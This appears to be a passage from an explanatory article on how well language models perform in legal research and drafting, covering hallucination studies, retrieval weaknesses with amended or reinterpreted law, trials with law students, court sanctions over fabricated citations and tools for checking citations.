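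VentureBeat gives a time in hours only for the reading and sorting, although its headline describes compressing months of implementation into hours. The two laws also differed, and the company had improved its other tools in between. It is fair to conclude that language models made finding the relevant law much faster and probably helped with encoding it, but how much sooner the whole update was ready is unknown. Human experts still had to confirm the results, because a tax program used by millions has to be almost perfectly accurate.

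### What counted as a hallucination in 2024

Legal research is harder to organise this way because a lawyer may ask about anything. Two studies from 2024 shaped the early debate about using language models for it. In the first, Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked general models specific questions about random American federal cases, such as who had written the opinion. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with court records or, where they had no record to check, if the model contradicted itself. Hallucination rates ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. According to Law360 Canada, the models also often failed to correct false legal assumptions in the questions.

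The second study, by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested commercial tools that search a legal database first and pass the results to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They found hallucinations in 17 to 33 per cent of answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). An answer counted if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. Many of the cited cases were real, but the tool had misread them or applied them to the wrong point, so the 33 per cent figure does not mean that a third of the answers cited invented cases.

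Every model that the two studies tested is now obsolete, so their results do not describe current systems. In October 2025 an independent test by Vals AI put about 200 American legal research questions to three specialised legal products, to ChatGPT with web search and to lawyers working without AI. The four AI systems scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent. The test did not include the largest legal publishers' products, so it does not update Magesh's figures for those tools.

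*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more recent but less independent evidence from Harvey's test of briefs written by language models. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

### Why real sources can still mislead

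A common kind of retrieval converts the question and every passage in the database into long lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent their meaning. It returns the passages whose vectors point in the direction most similar to the question's. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, the usual measure is

similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

This formula does not represent whether a passage was in force on a particular date. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives the example of a Brazilian constitutional article that lists social rights, to which an amendment added housing in 2000. If somebody asks whether the right to housing was in the constitution in 1999, the current text matches the question closely but gives the wrong answer. The older version has nearly the same words, so its vector is almost identical.

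Courts can change how a law applies while its text stays the same. The Brazilian constitution's presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988, but courts held in 1991 that a convicted person could be imprisoned after losing a first appeal, reversed this in 2009, restored it in 2016 and reversed it again in 2019. A tool that accurately retrieves only the constitution's text would miss all four decisions.

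Retrieval can also cut a rule into pieces that mean little on their own. One fragment of the constitution mentions only "religious entities and temples of any cult". To learn that the state may not tax them, a reader needs the opening words of the article and an item between those words and the fragment.

De Martim argues that larger models will not solve this and that legal databases should record each version of a provision, when it applied and which official act changed it. De Martim uses examples to explain the failures well but did not measure how often they happen, and a current model that can run several searches might find the amendment of 2000 on its own. Recording dates and official acts would make the answer more reliable, but it would also require more knowledge acquisition, which legislatures could do most easily when they pass each law.

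A correct search doesn't guarantee a correct summary either, because the model writes its own description of the case. Such an error can survive a correction, as it did in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in January 2026. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a lawyer had used AI to revise a brief without checking the citations. When the other side complained of invented quotations, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, which the other side then had to point out as well.

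### Trials with law students

These tests evaluate the tool alone, but the person using it may correct its mistakes or add others. Randomised trials measure how well people work with the tool. Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz ran an early trial with 60 law students at the University of Minnesota. The students drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client, with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing whether GPT-4 had been used. GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, and the weakest students gained most. It reduced the time spent on all four tasks, by amounts ranging from about 12 per cent for the memo to 32 per cent for the contract.

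Schwarcz and other colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025 with 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan and six tasks. They randomly assigned the students to work with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a research product that retrieves legal sources), or without AI. This time both tools clearly improved quality. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent and 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview.

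Productivity here means the quality score divided by the time taken, so a large gain can come mostly from speed. For example, a memo that is 10 per cent better and takes 40 per cent less time raises productivity by 83 per cent (1.1/0.6 − 1). Students with o1-preview submitted some hallucinated material, while those with Vincent submitted about as much as those without AI. This is fairly good evidence that retrieval reduces the errors that reach the finished work. But the participants were students, the tools are now old, and nobody counted the time a supervising lawyer would have needed to review the results.

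### Fabricated citations in court

Graders looked for mistakes in the trials, but in a real case a mistake may first come to light in front of a judge. The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked about the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. A laboratory test could have predicted that ChatGPT would invent cases, but not that lawyers would defend them in court.

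Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions involving hallucinations in legal filings. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

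The decline may be smaller than it looks. The figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 for earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older decisions since then, and will probably add more for the latest quarters too.

The database also has no denominator, since nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI. The number of recorded cases is roughly

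recorded cases = *N* × *e* × *u* × *d*

where *N* is the number of filings drafted with AI, *e* the share in which the AI made something up, *u* the share of those that the filer failed to correct, and *d* the share of the remaining ones that a court noticed and wrote about. If *N* doubles while *e* falls by half, the count stays the same. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so a fake citation that nobody spots never enters the total.

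AI use is almost certainly growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If *N* is rising and the count really is falling, at least one of the other three must have fallen. Better models would reduce *e*, more careful lawyers would reduce *u*, and judges who tired of the subject and stopped writing about it would reduce *d*. Charlotin's explanation is plausible, but these figures are not enough to distinguish it from the other two.

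### Who does the checking

Programs can now do the easiest part of checking a citation, which is looking up whether the case exists. The Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation where Hicks works, has free tools that compare citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flag those they cannot find. To learn whether a court has since overturned a real case, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treated it. The established citators require a paid subscription, but the Free Law Project is building a free one. More than 80 volunteer legal experts have helped label cases as good or bad law to test it.

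A person has to do the other checks in Hicks's list. They include reading the case to see whether it supports the point, and only a lawyer who knows the client can tell that a brief has given up a good argument. UNC Law Library mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate.

When filers don't check AI output, others have to. New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal court's warning that opponents and judges may spend countless hours separating fact from fiction. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that one court made a lawyer pay the other side more than $55,000 for time spent on AI fabrications. Estimates of the time AI saves lawyers should subtract the time others lose, which the trials with students could not measure.

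More than 800 of the recorded cases involve licensed lawyers, but most involve people representing themselves, who often use AI because they cannot get a lawyer. A free lookup tool can show them that a cited case exists, but working out whether it helps them takes the legal skill they were hoping the AI would supply.
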